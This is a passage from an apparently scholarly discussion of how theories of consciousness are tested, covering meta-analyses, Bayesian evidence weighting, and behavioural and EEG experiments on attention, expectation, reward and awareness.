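If theories can be made to fit unwelcome results, published studies will probably favour whichever theory the researchers had in mind. Yaron and colleagues checked this in *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), using 412 experiments from 365 papers published between 2001 and 2019. In each experiment, brain data were interpreted in the light of workspace theory, integrated information theory, recurrent processing theory or higher-order theory. Only 15% challenged a theory, and only 7% tested the predictions of more than one. About a third were designed to test a prediction, and these were more likely to challenge a theory.

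The researchers then trained a classifier to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, whether the results supported each of three theories. They left out higher-order theory because it had too few studies. The classifier was right 80% of the time. Guessing based only on how often each theory was supported would have been right 68% of the time, so the methods improved the prediction by about 13 percentage points.

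The most informative feature was whether a study compared overall states, such as waking and anaesthesia, or particular contents, such as seen and missed pictures. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% studied states, while 73% of those that supported workspace theory and 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory studied contents. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two types of study separately, most of the effect disappeared. The classifier did no better than chance on studies of states. On studies of contents, adding the recording technique raised its accuracy from 57% to 63%.

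Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, says that a study's design alone was enough to predict which theory it supported. The classifier did do better than guessing, but the link was weaker than this claim suggests. Supporters of different theories were mostly studying different things. Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, similarly concludes that there is almost no dialogue between the theories.

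The timing data are more worrying. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting workspace theory placed the first brain activity linked to awareness at 340 milliseconds on average, and those supporting recurrent processing theory placed it at 228, so each set matched its own theory's prediction. Researchers also had a lot of freedom in what they counted, with reported times for the P3 alone ranging from 130 to 908 milliseconds. Of the five accounts, only global access is in the database, so there are no comparable figures for the other four.

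### Whether a failed prediction refutes a theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the analysis and the conditions. When the prediction fails, researchers cannot tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions was wrong.

In Whyte and Smith's simulation, the upper level was less active on trials where the model missed the square than on trials where it reported the square, but its activity on missed trials still carried some information about the square. Two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from this same activity. One who compared average activity would find a clear difference between seen and missed trials, which would seem to confirm that only conscious information reaches the upper level. One who searched for patterns could detect the square on missed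 trials too, and might conclude that the theory was false.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted Duhem's point but thought some defences of a theory were better than others. He distinguished a theory's core claims from the other assumptions that its defenders may change. A research programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions that prove correct, and degenerating if they only explain failures away. Whyte and Smith say that workspace theory risked degenerating when its proponents gave up the P3 without replacing it with a new prediction. By the same standard, their own model needs to correctly predict results that nobody had when they built it. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, also denies that joint tests by rival theorists are crucial experiments, in which one result establishes one theory and eliminates the other.

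A more radical objection is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. In a recurrent network, signals loop back, so the network computes its answer over several steps. An engineer can copy the network once for each step and connect each copy to the next, so that signals only travel forwards. A network of 100 units that runs for 50 steps becomes a chain of 5,000 units, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs over those 50 steps.

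Reports are outputs, so the two networks would give identical reports. Some theories, including integrated information theory and Lamme's theory, hold that consciousness requires feedback or a particular causal structure. Doerig and colleagues argue that such a theory is false if the chain is conscious, and that if the chain is not conscious, no experiment could confirm that the two networks differ in consciousness.

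Defenders of integrated information theory reply that the argument treats reports as the only evidence about experience. They also say that scientists can establish what accompanies experience in humans and then extend what they find to stranger systems, as they do in other sciences. This is reasonable for human brains, but any conclusion about the chain would still rest on the theory alone.

The argument is a weaker objection to accounts of awareness-like control, because the term refers to what a system can do, and the chain can do everything the original network can within those 50 steps. But it shows that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether ignition produced a report, since the chain has no loops to ignite. To find out, they have to look inside the system or change it. For example, cutting one feedback connection in the original removes its contribution at every step,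 while cutting the corresponding connection in the chain removes it at only one step.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the problem in 2021. A test compares what a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what the experimenter infers from its reports or behaviour. If the inner workings can change while the reports stay the same, as in unfolding, the theory's prediction can change while the experimenter's inference does not. The theory must then be wrong about at least one version of the system. If the prediction depends only on the reports, it can never be wrong.

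Theorists can avoid much of the first problem by limiting their claims to human brains, where nobody can swap the inner workings at will. The second problem is more pressing for the accounts compared here. The upper level's confidence in Whyte and Smith's model, like availability to working memory in Prinz's theory, needs a measure that doesn't rely on reports. An experimenter could estimate that confidence from brain activity, using a method fixed before anyone looks at what the participants said.

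### Weighing results by their probability

Duhem's problem makes a single decisive refutation unlikely, but results can still favour one theory over another by degrees. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose that rival theorists score their theories on a common scale of evidence and update the scores as results arrive. Bayes' rule for two theories A and B is

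$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the result favours A. The ratios of independent results multiply. The table shows some cases for a reader who starts out undecided.

| Outcome | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Belief in A afterwards |
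|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weak predictions, all correct | 0.7 each | 0.6 each | 4.7 | 82% |
| Ten weak predictions, seven correct | 0.7 each | 0.6 each | 1.2 | 55% |
| One sharp prediction, correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| One sharp prediction, wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |

Ten successes in a row on weak tests provide about half as much evidence as one success that the rival theory made unlikely. Such a run would also be unlikely, because if A is true, only about seven of the ten predictions should come out right. Measured by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, one sharp test provides as much evidence as about 81 weak ones. If the ten results share a flaw, such as a badly calibrated display, they may provide hardly more evidence than one result. The long list of findings that fit workspace theory has persuaded few of its opponents because they can fit most of the same findings.

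Doubts about a test's assumptions also affect the calculation. Suppose the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 hold only if the experimenters kept attention constant, which is 60% likely, and that otherwise the result has a probability of 0.5 under either theory. The probability under A becomes $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, and under B it becomes 0.26. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 2.8. Checking whether attention stayed constant could therefore be more informative than running the experiment again.

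Flexibility counts against a theory under the same arithmetic. A theory that fits four possible outcomes equally well gives each a probability of 0.25. A theory that commits to one of them might give it 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. If that prediction is right, the committed theory gains on the flexible one by a factor of 3.4, and if it is wrong, it loses by a factor of 5. Mergers of theories can be judged the same way, as long as their proponents state the probabilities beforehand.

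Robinson and colleagues have registered predictions in roughly this form. In their experiment, a moving pattern makes a stationary target vanish from awareness. Participants then either move their eyes to where the target was, or keep them still while the display moves so that the retina receives the same input. Active inference predicts, with high confidence, that the target will reappear sooner after an eye movement. Integrated information theory and neurorepresentationalism predict either the same result or no difference, with low and medium confidence respectively.

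Suppose active inference gives "sooner" a probability of 0.8 and "no difference" 0.15, while a rival gives each of them 0.45. If the target reappears sooner, the evidence favours active inference by only 1.8 to 1. If there is no difference, it favours the rival by 3 to 1. The experiment can therefore provide stronger evidence against active inference than for it. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the consortium behind these experiments will combine all their results using the scheme of Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston.

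*Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that large joint tests cover only a few of the more than two dozen theories, and that nobody knows how to weigh their results against one another. The Bayesian scheme answers the second objection but not the first, because a likelihood ratio compares only the theories in it. For example, a result with a probability of 0.09 under theory A and 0.01 under theory B favours A by 9 to 1, even if a third theory gave it a much higher probability. The scheme also relies on theorists to state honest probabilities, and a cautious theorist can protect a theory by hedging.

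Researchers could also use these probabilities to choose which experiment to run. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system for comparing three theories of how people sort things into categories. Language models propose versions of the theories, and a program selects the experiments that would best separate them. On simulated data, the system identified the theory that had generated the results, though less reliably when there was a lot of noise. Using it on awareness would require a version of each account that makes numerical predictions, and relevance realisation does not have one yet.

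### Five manipulations compared

The table compares the five accounts' predictions for five possible experimental interventions. "Distinct" marks a prediction that no other account in the row shares, "shared" marks one that is compatible with at least one other account, and "open" means that the account makes no prediction without further assumptions.

| Manipulation | Global access | Attention | Prediction and free energy | Reward prediction | Relevance |
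|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove awareness, keep attention | Distinct: attention boosts brief effects, but ignition is missing | Distinct: impossible (Prinz), or attention is harder to control (Graziano) | Open: depends on the precision the task needs | Open: learning may continue | Open |
| Vary expectation, hold attention fixed | Open | Distinct: no effect if the sensory signal is unchanged (Prinz) | Distinct: expected things are easier to see | Open | Open |
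| Change what a reward is worth, hold expectation fixed | Open: reward may affect entry | Open: reward may attract attention | Shared: influence follows current preferences | Distinct: the old value persists until relearned | Shared: influence follows current needs |
| Block broadcast, keep local processing | Shared: report and new uses fail, local effects survive | Distinct: awareness survives if working memory could still take up the signal (Prinz) | Shared: same as global access (Whyte and Smith) | Shared: simple learned responses survive | Open: depends on whether selection uses broadcast |
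| Remove the need to report | Shared: broadcast continues | Shared: no change if attention is unchanged | Shared: confidence stays high, though the late wave may shrink | Open: matters if reporting earned a reward | Distinct: the stimulus matters less and loses influence |

Ten of the 25 cells are open, and six of those belong to reward prediction and relevance, which did not begin as theories of awareness. Testing them on the first two rows would require extra assumptions, and a failed prediction would probably count against those assumptions rather than the accounts.

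Blocking broadcast is a limited test of workspace theory because active inference can predict the same result. Whyte and Smith suggest that general anaesthesia resembles cutting the connection between the two levels of their active inference model. The upper level would then lose its information about the input, and the model would fail just as a workspace would. Removing the report has a similar limitation. *An active inference model of conscious access*, by Whyte, Hohwy and Smith, reconciles findings with and without report by treating entry to working memory as an action that the brain selects, so active inference can accommodate frontal activity that depends on the task.

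Varying expectation at fixed attention is more promising, because Prinz and the predictive theorists predict different results. The two are hard to vary separately, since people tend to attend to the place where they expect something to happen. Whyte and Smith propose using two cues. The first, at the start of each block of trials, indicates the side where a patch of stripes is likely to appear, and is right 75% of the time. The second, on every trial, indicates which side to attend to but doesn't predict where the patch will appear. The delay before a mask sets the strength of the stimulus. The design has twelve conditions, which combine three levels of expectation, two of attention and two of strength. Participants make a forced choice and also say what they saw, so the experimenter can check whether expectation helps them see the patch or only makes them more inclined to say they did.

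## Behavioural experiments that vary attention, expectation and reward separately

On the station platform, attention, expectation and reward all favoured the same man. In a laboratory, experimenters can try to vary one while keeping the others constant. Attention is the easiest of the three to separate from awareness, because things that people do not see can still attract their attention.

### Attention to things people do not see

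Most of these experiments use a task that the psychologist Michael Posner developed. A cue flashes at one place on a screen, and a moment later a target appears there or somewhere else. If the cue attracted attention, people respond faster to a target in the same place. The difference in reaction time is usually less than 50 milliseconds, but it lets researchers measure attention without asking people about it.

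In 1999 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz tested such cues on GY, a man with blindsight. Damage to his primary visual cortex had left him blind on one side, yet he could often guess correctly about things there that he said he did not see. He responded better to targets in the blind area when a cue had indicated where they would appear, even if the cue was also in the blind area and some distance from the target. The study's main weakness is its reliance on one man, who had taken part in vision experiments for years and sometimes had a feeling that something had happened. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report.

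Prinz could still reply that GY attended only to a location. In 2013 Liam Norman, Heywood and Kentridge tested people with normal sight, using rectangles hidden in a rapidly flickering pattern. People could not see the rectangles, but they responded faster when the cue and the target fell on the same rectangle than when they fell on different ones, so their attention had followed unseen objects. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* calls this compelling evidence that attention is not sufficient for consciousness. Prinz would have to say that the rectangles were never available to working memory, and nobody independently measured whether they were.

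### How well people control attention without awareness

Graziano's attention schema theory predicts that people can attend to an unseen stimulus but will control that attention badly. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) tested three forms of this prediction in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*.

In the first experiment, 75 people were shown a white spot for about 50 milliseconds, followed by a ring that masked it. They reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials when the ring came immediately, and on 80% when it came about 50 milliseconds later. A target then appeared between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot, with a different group of 15 people for each of five delays. When the ring came later, the spot's effect on attention was about the same at every target delay. When the ring came immediately, the effect varied strongly with the target delay, and at 270 milliseconds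 it was larger than the effect of a visible spot.

The second experiment repeated this with 75 new people but did not ask whether they had seen the spot, so they had no reason to keep attending to it. Normally, attention goes to an irrelevant flash and then briefly avoids that place, an effect called inhibition of return. This avoidance appeared at 485 milliseconds when the mask came late, but when the mask came immediately, attention only returned to neutral.

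In the third experiment, 26 people looked for a single dark pixel close to their threshold of visibility. The target appeared 50 milliseconds after the pixel. Higher-contrast pixels attracted more attention, mainly on trials where people were certain they had not seen the pixel.

The results matched all three predictions, but people were sometimes aware of the spot in the "unaware" condition. They reported it on 30% of trials with the immediate mask, compared with 11% when there was no spot. Webb and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment using only trials on which people's answers matched the intended condition, and the pattern hardly changed. They could not repeat this check for the second experiment because they had not asked people whether they saw the spot.

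Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, separated awareness of a cue from awareness of what it meant. A ring flashed at one of several places, and half a second later a tilted line appeared nearby. The line usually appeared on the same side of the ring for each person, left for some people and right for others. Faster responses at the ring's location would indicate that the ring had attracted attention, and faster responses on the likely side would indicate that people had learned to shift attention there.

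| Experiment | People analysed | What they were aware of | Pull of the ring (ms) | Shift to the likely side (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Ring and rule | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 25 | Ring only | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 27 | Neither | 7.4 | 3.8 (not significant) |
| 4 | 36 | Neither | – | No clear effect for 500 trials, then 10.7 |
| 5 | 30 | Ring only | – | 9.5 |
| 6 | 44 | Ring only | – | 10.5 in training, then 13.7 at new locations |

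People in the second experiment learned to shift their attention although none of them could state the rule, so a conscious strategy cannot explain the shift. In the third experiment, people did not see the ring. It still attracted their attention, but they did not reliably use it to shift attention to the likely side. Eye tracking in the fifth experiment showed that the shift did not depend on eye movements. In the sixth, people applied the rule at untrained locations, but the effect disappeared after the first block of trials because the ring predicted nothing there.

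Wilterson and colleagues did not directly compare the second and third experiments. The learned shift differed between them by 6.7 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 5.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The fourth experiment provides better evidence because people who did not see the ring needed more than 500 trials to show an effect that people who saw it showed within 200. But the visible rings were red and the unseen ones were the same black as the mask, so the groups differed in signal strength as well as awareness. The experimenters asked about awareness only at the end, to avoid drawing attention to the ring.

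Cues that GY could not see directed his attention elsewhere, which is difficult to reconcile with a strict version of Graziano's prediction. GY's long experience might explain this if, as Wilterson and colleagues suggest, a slow kind of learning does not require a model of attention.

### Whether workspace theory predicts the same loss of control

Wilterson and colleagues argue that the simplest workspace theory does not fit these results. If awareness arises when attention boosts a signal far enough, they reason, an unseen stimulus should never attract more attention than a comparable visible one. Yet unseen stimuli attracted more attention at one delay in Webb and colleagues' first experiment. They also did in a 2006 study by Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues, in which distractors too weak to notice disrupted performance more than visible ones.

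This is a fair objection to a theory in which attention alone decides what enters the workspace. But Dehaene and colleagues also require a strong enough stimulus, and an early mask weakens the signal. Tsushima's result also fits workspace theory, since its proponents expect people to have trouble countering a distractor that was never broadcast.

Workspace theory can also explain much of the rest. It predicts that an unseen cue has only a brief effect, so the effect should depend on when the target appears. A cue that enters the workspace has a longer-lasting effect and can support learning across the half-second gap in Wilterson and colleagues' task.

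Even the effect of contrast follows from the ignition equation given earlier. Below the tipping point, raising the input from 1.0 to 1.7 increases the final activity from about 0.02 to 0.07. Above it, raising the input from 1.9 to 3 increases the activity by less than 0.001. If attention follows this activity, contrast should matter much more for unseen stimuli. Webb and colleagues reply that 50 milliseconds is too soon for a conscious decision, but that was only the delay before the target appeared, and people then had up to a second to respond. A harder problem for this explanation is that the equation also gives seen stimuli far more activity overall, while Webb and colleagues found no overall difference in attention between seen and unseen pixels.

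Inhibition of return is the best evidence for Graziano's theory in this set, because most researchers consider it automatic and it should not need a broadcast. However, earlier studies disagreed about whether it occurs without awareness, and Webb and colleagues say their experiment may have missed a small effect.

A better test would give people the missing information in another way, for example with a tone that indicates where an unseen ring has just appeared. Workspace theory predicts that they could shift attention almost as well as people who saw the ring, since its location would be broadcast. On Graziano's theory, they should still do worse than those who saw it, unless their brains had used the tone to correct the model of attention.

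### What people still know about things they fail to notice

Inattentional blindness is the standard evidence that awareness requires attention, and workspace theory, Prinz's theory and Graziano's all rely on it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 79% of people in an early study missed a woman with an umbrella walking through a ball game. In a later study, 46% missed a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers counted people as having missed these events if they answered "no" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

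Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested whether people who say they didn't notice an unexpected object really saw nothing. They ran five preregistered online experiments with more than 25,000 people in total, each of whom had only one critical trial. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared near the edge of the display for 200 milliseconds. Of the 374 people analysed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of them answered correctly.

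The third experiment repeated this with 5,296 people and asked how confident they were. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, with a $d'$ of 0.34. In the fifth experiment, a green or orange shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted the bounces of white squares. Those who missed it were slightly sensitive to its colour ($d' = 0.12$) and shape ($d' = 0.23$), but showed no reliable sensitivity to its location.

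Some participants saw no extra object but got the same questions, which allowed Nartker and colleagues to measure how cautious people were. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people reported an object that was there and about 7% reported one that was not. The usual measure of caution is the criterion,

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

which is zero when a person favours neither answer and positive when she leans towards "no". Here it was 0.45, with a $d'$ of 2.01. People with the same sensitivity and no bias would have said "yes" to 84% of the objects, so the share of people apparently blind to the object would have dropped from 29% to 16%.

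This is strong evidence that a "no" often doesn't mean that a person took in nothing. But with only one answer from each person, we can't tell how the sensitivity was spread among them. In the first experiment, the 63.6% could mean that everyone who denied noticing the line had a faint impression of it, or that 27% of them knew where it was and the rest guessed. Some people's high confidence makes simple reluctance less likely but doesn't rule out a mixture.

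Nartker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people were dimly aware of the objects, and conclude that awareness of some features survives inattention. Two other explanations fit equally well. Information about the objects may have guided people's answers without awareness, as it may have done for the missed patches in Koenig and He's experiment. Or the main task may have left some attention for the extra object. No one measured how much attention the object got, and if it got some, the experiment did not produce awareness without attention.

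The finding matters for awareness-like control however one interprets it. Koenig and He's volunteers knew before each patch that they would have to judge its orientation. Most of Nartker and colleagues' participants had no reason to expect a question about a line, yet some could use information about the line to answer it. This flexibility is limited, because the question specified what to consider and offered only two options.

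In *Constructing Experience*, Clarke describes experiments in which a face, a coloured circle or a grid of letters repeatedly appeared where people were not attending. When the experimenters left the stimulus out, people often reported seeing it anyway. Clarke concludes that expectation can produce an illusory experience without attention, which would contradict Prinz's theory. But people who have seen a face on every earlier trial have good reason to say "yes" even if they experienced nothing this time, so the reports alone are weak evidence of an illusion.

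### Whether expected images reach awareness sooner

To find out how expectation affects the perception of real images, experimenters vary it separately from the images. In *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness*, Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues (2015) used continuous flash suppression, in which changing coloured patterns shown to one eye hide a picture shown to the other. The picture's contrast rose steadily over 6.5 seconds while the patterns faded, and people pressed a key as soon as they saw any picture. According to Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2014), in *Breaking continuous flash suppression*, researchers treat the time taken to respond as a measure of access to awareness.

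In the first experiment, a word appeared before each trial. After "face", a face followed on 74% of trials, a house on 10% and nothing on 16%. After "house", the face and house percentages were swapped. The word "neutral" gave no information. Pinto and colleagues set out three possible results. Expectation should make no difference if stimuli compete for a workspace regardless of what is expected. Expected pictures should reach awareness sooner if awareness depends on confirming a prediction, and surprising ones should do so if it depends on a prediction failing.

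The 37 people analysed responded faster to expected pictures than to unexpected ones. The average difference was modest, about 0.4 of its standard deviation across people. The advantage over neutral trials narrowly missed statistical significance, but Pinto and colleagues concluded from their four experiments that expected pictures reached awareness faster than neutral or unexpected ones. Meijs, Slagter and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Interactions between Top–Down Expectations and Conscious Awareness*, similarly found in three attentional blink experiments that valid expectations made people more likely to see a stimulus.

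Response bias could explain a faster key press. Everyone pressed the same key for faces and houses, so preparing a particular movement could not favour the expected picture. But someone who expects a face may press after seeing a single curve, when someone who expects a house would wait to see more. The picture gained about 15% of its full contrast every second, so a person who needed 1.5 percentage points less contrast would press a tenth of a second sooner. Pinto and colleagues found no significant increase in false alarms after informative words. This rules out a general readiness to press, but not a lower standard for faces alone, which would cause few false alarms if the patterns rarely look like a face.

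Timo Stein and Marius Peelen separated sensitivity from response bias in 2015 by asking people where a hidden picture was instead of when they saw it. A cue word such as "car" gave no information about location, so a bias towards reporting cars could not help anyone choose the correct side. People still located pictures more accurately when the word matched the picture, so expectation had increased their sensitivity and not only their willingness to say they saw something.

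It is less certain that attention stayed constant. Someone who reads "face" may attend to curves and skin tones, which would strengthen the signal from a face even if she kept her eyes and attention on the same location. *Color Can Shorten Breakthrough Times in Continuous Flash Suppression through Increased Salience* shows that making a picture more conspicuous or more relevant to the task can also make it appear sooner. Prinz could therefore explain all these results by saying that the cues changed attention. The findings count against any account in which expectation has no effect, but separating expectation from attention would require a design like Whyte and Smith's, which uses different cues for each.

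### Reward without awareness

Rewards might influence people without their awareness, either by making them try harder for something they already value or by teaching them to value something new.

In 2007, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had people squeeze a handgrip to earn money. Before each squeeze, a picture of a one-pound or one-penny coin showed how much was at stake. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was too brief for them to say which coin it was. In 2008, the same laboratory tested learning in about 20 people using several masked symbols, each of which meant that pressing a key would win money, lose money or do neither. People learned to press more often after winning symbols than after losing ones, although they could not tell the symbols apart in a separate test.

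If the second result is correct, reward learning can guide a choice without awareness. But the test of awareness was a weak point in both studies, because occasional glimpses might affect a person's choices over many trials without showing up in a short test. Lina Skora and colleagues found no reward learning without awareness in their 2021 paper, *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*.

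Skora, Ryan Scott and Gerhard Jocham replicated this in 2024 and added a further test. People first learned what symbols meant in plain view, then saw the same symbols masked. They could not use what they had learned when they did not see the symbol. If unconscious learning had failed only because it was hard to link a masked symbol to a later outcome, people who already knew the link should have succeeded. The mask may still have left too weak a signal for any response, so the study shows more about the limits of masked symbols than about reward learning in general.

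Workspace theory predicts these failures well, because the outcome in such tasks arrives seconds after the symbol, and an unseen symbol should leave little trace by then. Temporal-difference learning makes no prediction until a theorist specifies whether an unseen symbol counts as a state. Pessiglione's coin result is easier to reconcile with the failures than his symbol result, because people already knew what the coins were worth and had to respond almost immediately.

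Reward affects attention more reliably. In 2011, Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis had people search for a red or green circle, with one colour usually earning them more money. The same people then searched for the shape that differed from the others, and colour no longer mattered. They were slower when another shape on the screen had the colour that used to earn more, so its old value still influenced them after it stopped being useful, as temporal-difference learning predicts. However, the colours were always visible and the experimenters did not measure awareness of them, so the study separates reward from current goals but not from awareness.

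People in that experiment might have kept attending to the colour out of habit, since it had once marked the target. Mike Le Pelley and colleagues ruled this out in 2015. In their task, a coloured distractor signalled that a large reward was available, but people lost the reward if they looked at the distractor. They still looked at it more often than at a distractor that signalled a small reward. An agent that chose where to look to get what it preferred should have learned to look away. A predictive theorist could reply that the colour attracted attention because it was informative about the reward. A version in which the two colours were equally informative but differed in value would test this.

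### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Many claims in these experiments depend on showing that someone was unaware, but a test that fails to find awareness is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose 20 people each do 20 two-choice trials on a masked symbol, and their true accuracy is 55%. A standard statistical test would miss their sensitivity about half the time, and the researcher would then report that they performed at chance. If the main task has hundreds of trials, it can easily reveal an effect of the same faint information. Adding trials to the awareness test helps, and a Bayesian analysis can provide positive evidence for chance performance. But the researcher still has to decide how much sensitivity counts as awareness, and objective tests cannot settle that because people may discriminate things they do not experience.

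Selecting unaware people after the experiment creates another problem, which the psychologist David Shanks set out in 2017. Suppose everyone's true accuracy on an awareness test is 60%. On a test with 20 questions, about a quarter of them will get 10 or fewer right through bad luck. This group's average score will be 46%, so they will look unaware, but if they took the test again they would average 60% because of regression to the mean. Any effect of the stimulus in this group will look unconscious, even though its members saw the stimulus as well as everyone else.

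Selecting trials by what people report can be just as misleading. Suppose dim pixels produce an average signal of 1 in the brain and darker ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and people report a pixel only when the signal exceeds 2.5. The averages are then 2.9 and 3.1 on seen trials, and 0.9 and 1.5 on unseen trials. Contrast appears to matter three times as much without awareness, as in Webb and colleagues' third experiment, even though awareness has no effect in this example. If the threshold were 1.5, contrast would appear to matter equally on seen and unseen trials. Participants in the experiment gave the highest and lowest ratings about equally often, so their threshold was probably less strict than 2.5 in the example, but the experiment needs a model of this selection before its result can be strong evidence about awareness.

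Criterion shifts can also look like changes in awareness. Suppose people have a $d'$ of 1.5 for a faint stimulus and no bias, so they report it on 77% of trials. If a reward for spotting it lowers their criterion by 0.5, they will report it on 89%. An experimenter who presents the stimulus on every trial will conclude that reward increased awareness. Trials without a stimulus would reveal the shift, because false reports would rise from 23% to 40%.

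Measuring the criterion doesn't fully solve this, because $c$ measures a preference for one answer but not its source. The people Clarke describes may have decided to say "yes" when in doubt, or their expectations may have made them experience a face that was not there. Either would lower the measured criterion in the same way.

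## Brain recordings with and without report

A brain signal that accompanied awareness even when people weren't asked what they saw would help distinguish changes in what people see from changes in how readily they say "yes". Workspace theorists long thought the P3b was such a signal.

### A late wave that follows the task

The P3b is the part of the P3 wave that workspace theorists linked to ignition. In electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, it appears as a broad positive wave over the centre and back of the head. It usually begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that people report, and is weak or absent after one they miss. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* notes that it occurs for stimuli in several senses and for many kinds of content, as a signal from a shared workspace should.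 One interpretation is that the wave reflects inhibition of activity unrelated to whatever has entered the workspace.

In most of these experiments, though, when people saw the stimulus, they also had to make a decision, remember it and press a key. Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing*, showed people pictures of animals and objects and used masks to make some of them invisible. On half of the trials people reported what they saw, and on the other half they just watched. Visible pictures produced a clear P3b when people reported them and none when they did not. Pitts's earlier experiment with the unexpected square, which Whyte and Smith later simulated, had produced similar evidence.

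The timing in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, an experiment with a video game, suggests that the P3b reflects deciding how to answer rather than awareness. The prompt to report came about half a second after the stimulus. The P3b came 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus, only 300 to 500 milliseconds after the prompt. The timing of a signal of awareness should not depend on the prompt.

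People with nothing to report might also pay less attention and see less, so the P3b could vanish because awareness is weaker. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*. In their first experiment, people experienced a degraded version of the stimulus when they had no report to make, as one would expect from accounts based on attention or relevance. But in the second experiment, degraded experience did not change the size of the P3b, so degraded experience cannot explain why the P3b disappears.

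A P3b may also occur without awareness. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting*, Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard describe a P3b to task-relevant colours that people apparently did not notice. They had not expected this result and found nothing similar for shapes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Earlier signals persist better without a report. *Perceptual awareness negativity*, by Dembski, Koch and Pitts, reviews evidence on a negative wave that comes from the sensory areas of whichever sense is involved. In vision it peaks around 200 milliseconds, which would fit Lamme's theory. Some late activity can also remain when the P3b disappears. In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, an experiment that kept decisions and memory to a minimum, awareness made no difference at the electrode where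 the P3b is usually measured, but other electrodes still showed differences between 350 and 600 milliseconds when people recognised a face.

### Two-state responses to faint sounds

Claire Sergent and colleagues looked for ignition in late activity of this kind. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, they recorded EEG from 20 people who heard two vowels, one at a time, in continuous noise. Each vowel lasted 200 milliseconds and had one of five loudness levels around the threshold of hearing. They heard 160 vowels at each level, plus 160 stretches of noise alone. In the active session, they named the vowel and rated how audible it was. In the passive session, on another day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated things between them, such as mental arithmetic or clicking on a green circle.

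Earlier studies had looked at how steeply the average response rises near threshold. Sergent and colleagues point out that this cannot settle the matter, because a response that always takes intermediate values can rise steeply too. The two possibilities differ in how much the response varies from trial to trial. If a fraction $p$ of the sounds ignite, ignition adds $\Delta$ to the activity, and activity otherwise varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the standard deviation across trials is

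$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 3. The standard deviation is about 1.8 when half of the sounds trigger ignition, and about 1.2 when 5% or 95% do. Without two states, it would stay at 1, however steeply the average rose. So ignition should make responses most variable for sounds that people hear about half the time.

The recordings fit this pattern, but only after the first 200 to 250 milliseconds. Before that, variability was flat or grew slightly with loudness. A model comparison favoured two states with a probability above 95% for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. Sergent and colleagues also sorted trials into high and low states without using people's answers. In more than three quarters of comparisons between a heard and an unheard sound, the heard sound looked more like the high state.

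In the passive session the P3b disappeared, as in the experiments on vision, but late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds, with a different distribution over the scalp. Its variability still peaked, but at louder sounds than in the active session, presumably because people were not listening for them. A classifier trained on active sessions could detect this late activity in passive ones almost as well as one trained on passive sessions. This suggests that the active response contains the passive one, plus the P3b and other task-related activity.

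The experimenters occasionally asked participants in the passive session what was on their mind. The participants chose "the sound" 19% of the time, and the state of their late brain activity after the last sound predicted this answer. The late activity looked the same in seven other people who never did the active task, so it was not a habit left over from reporting.

The result counts against accounts in which attention only strengthens a signal smoothly, and it supports workspace theory without relying on the P3b. But the evidence about awareness in the passive session is indirect. Someone who heard a vowel clearly while doing arithmetic might truthfully have said that the task was on her mind, so the late activity may have predicted what people were thinking about rather than everything they had heard.

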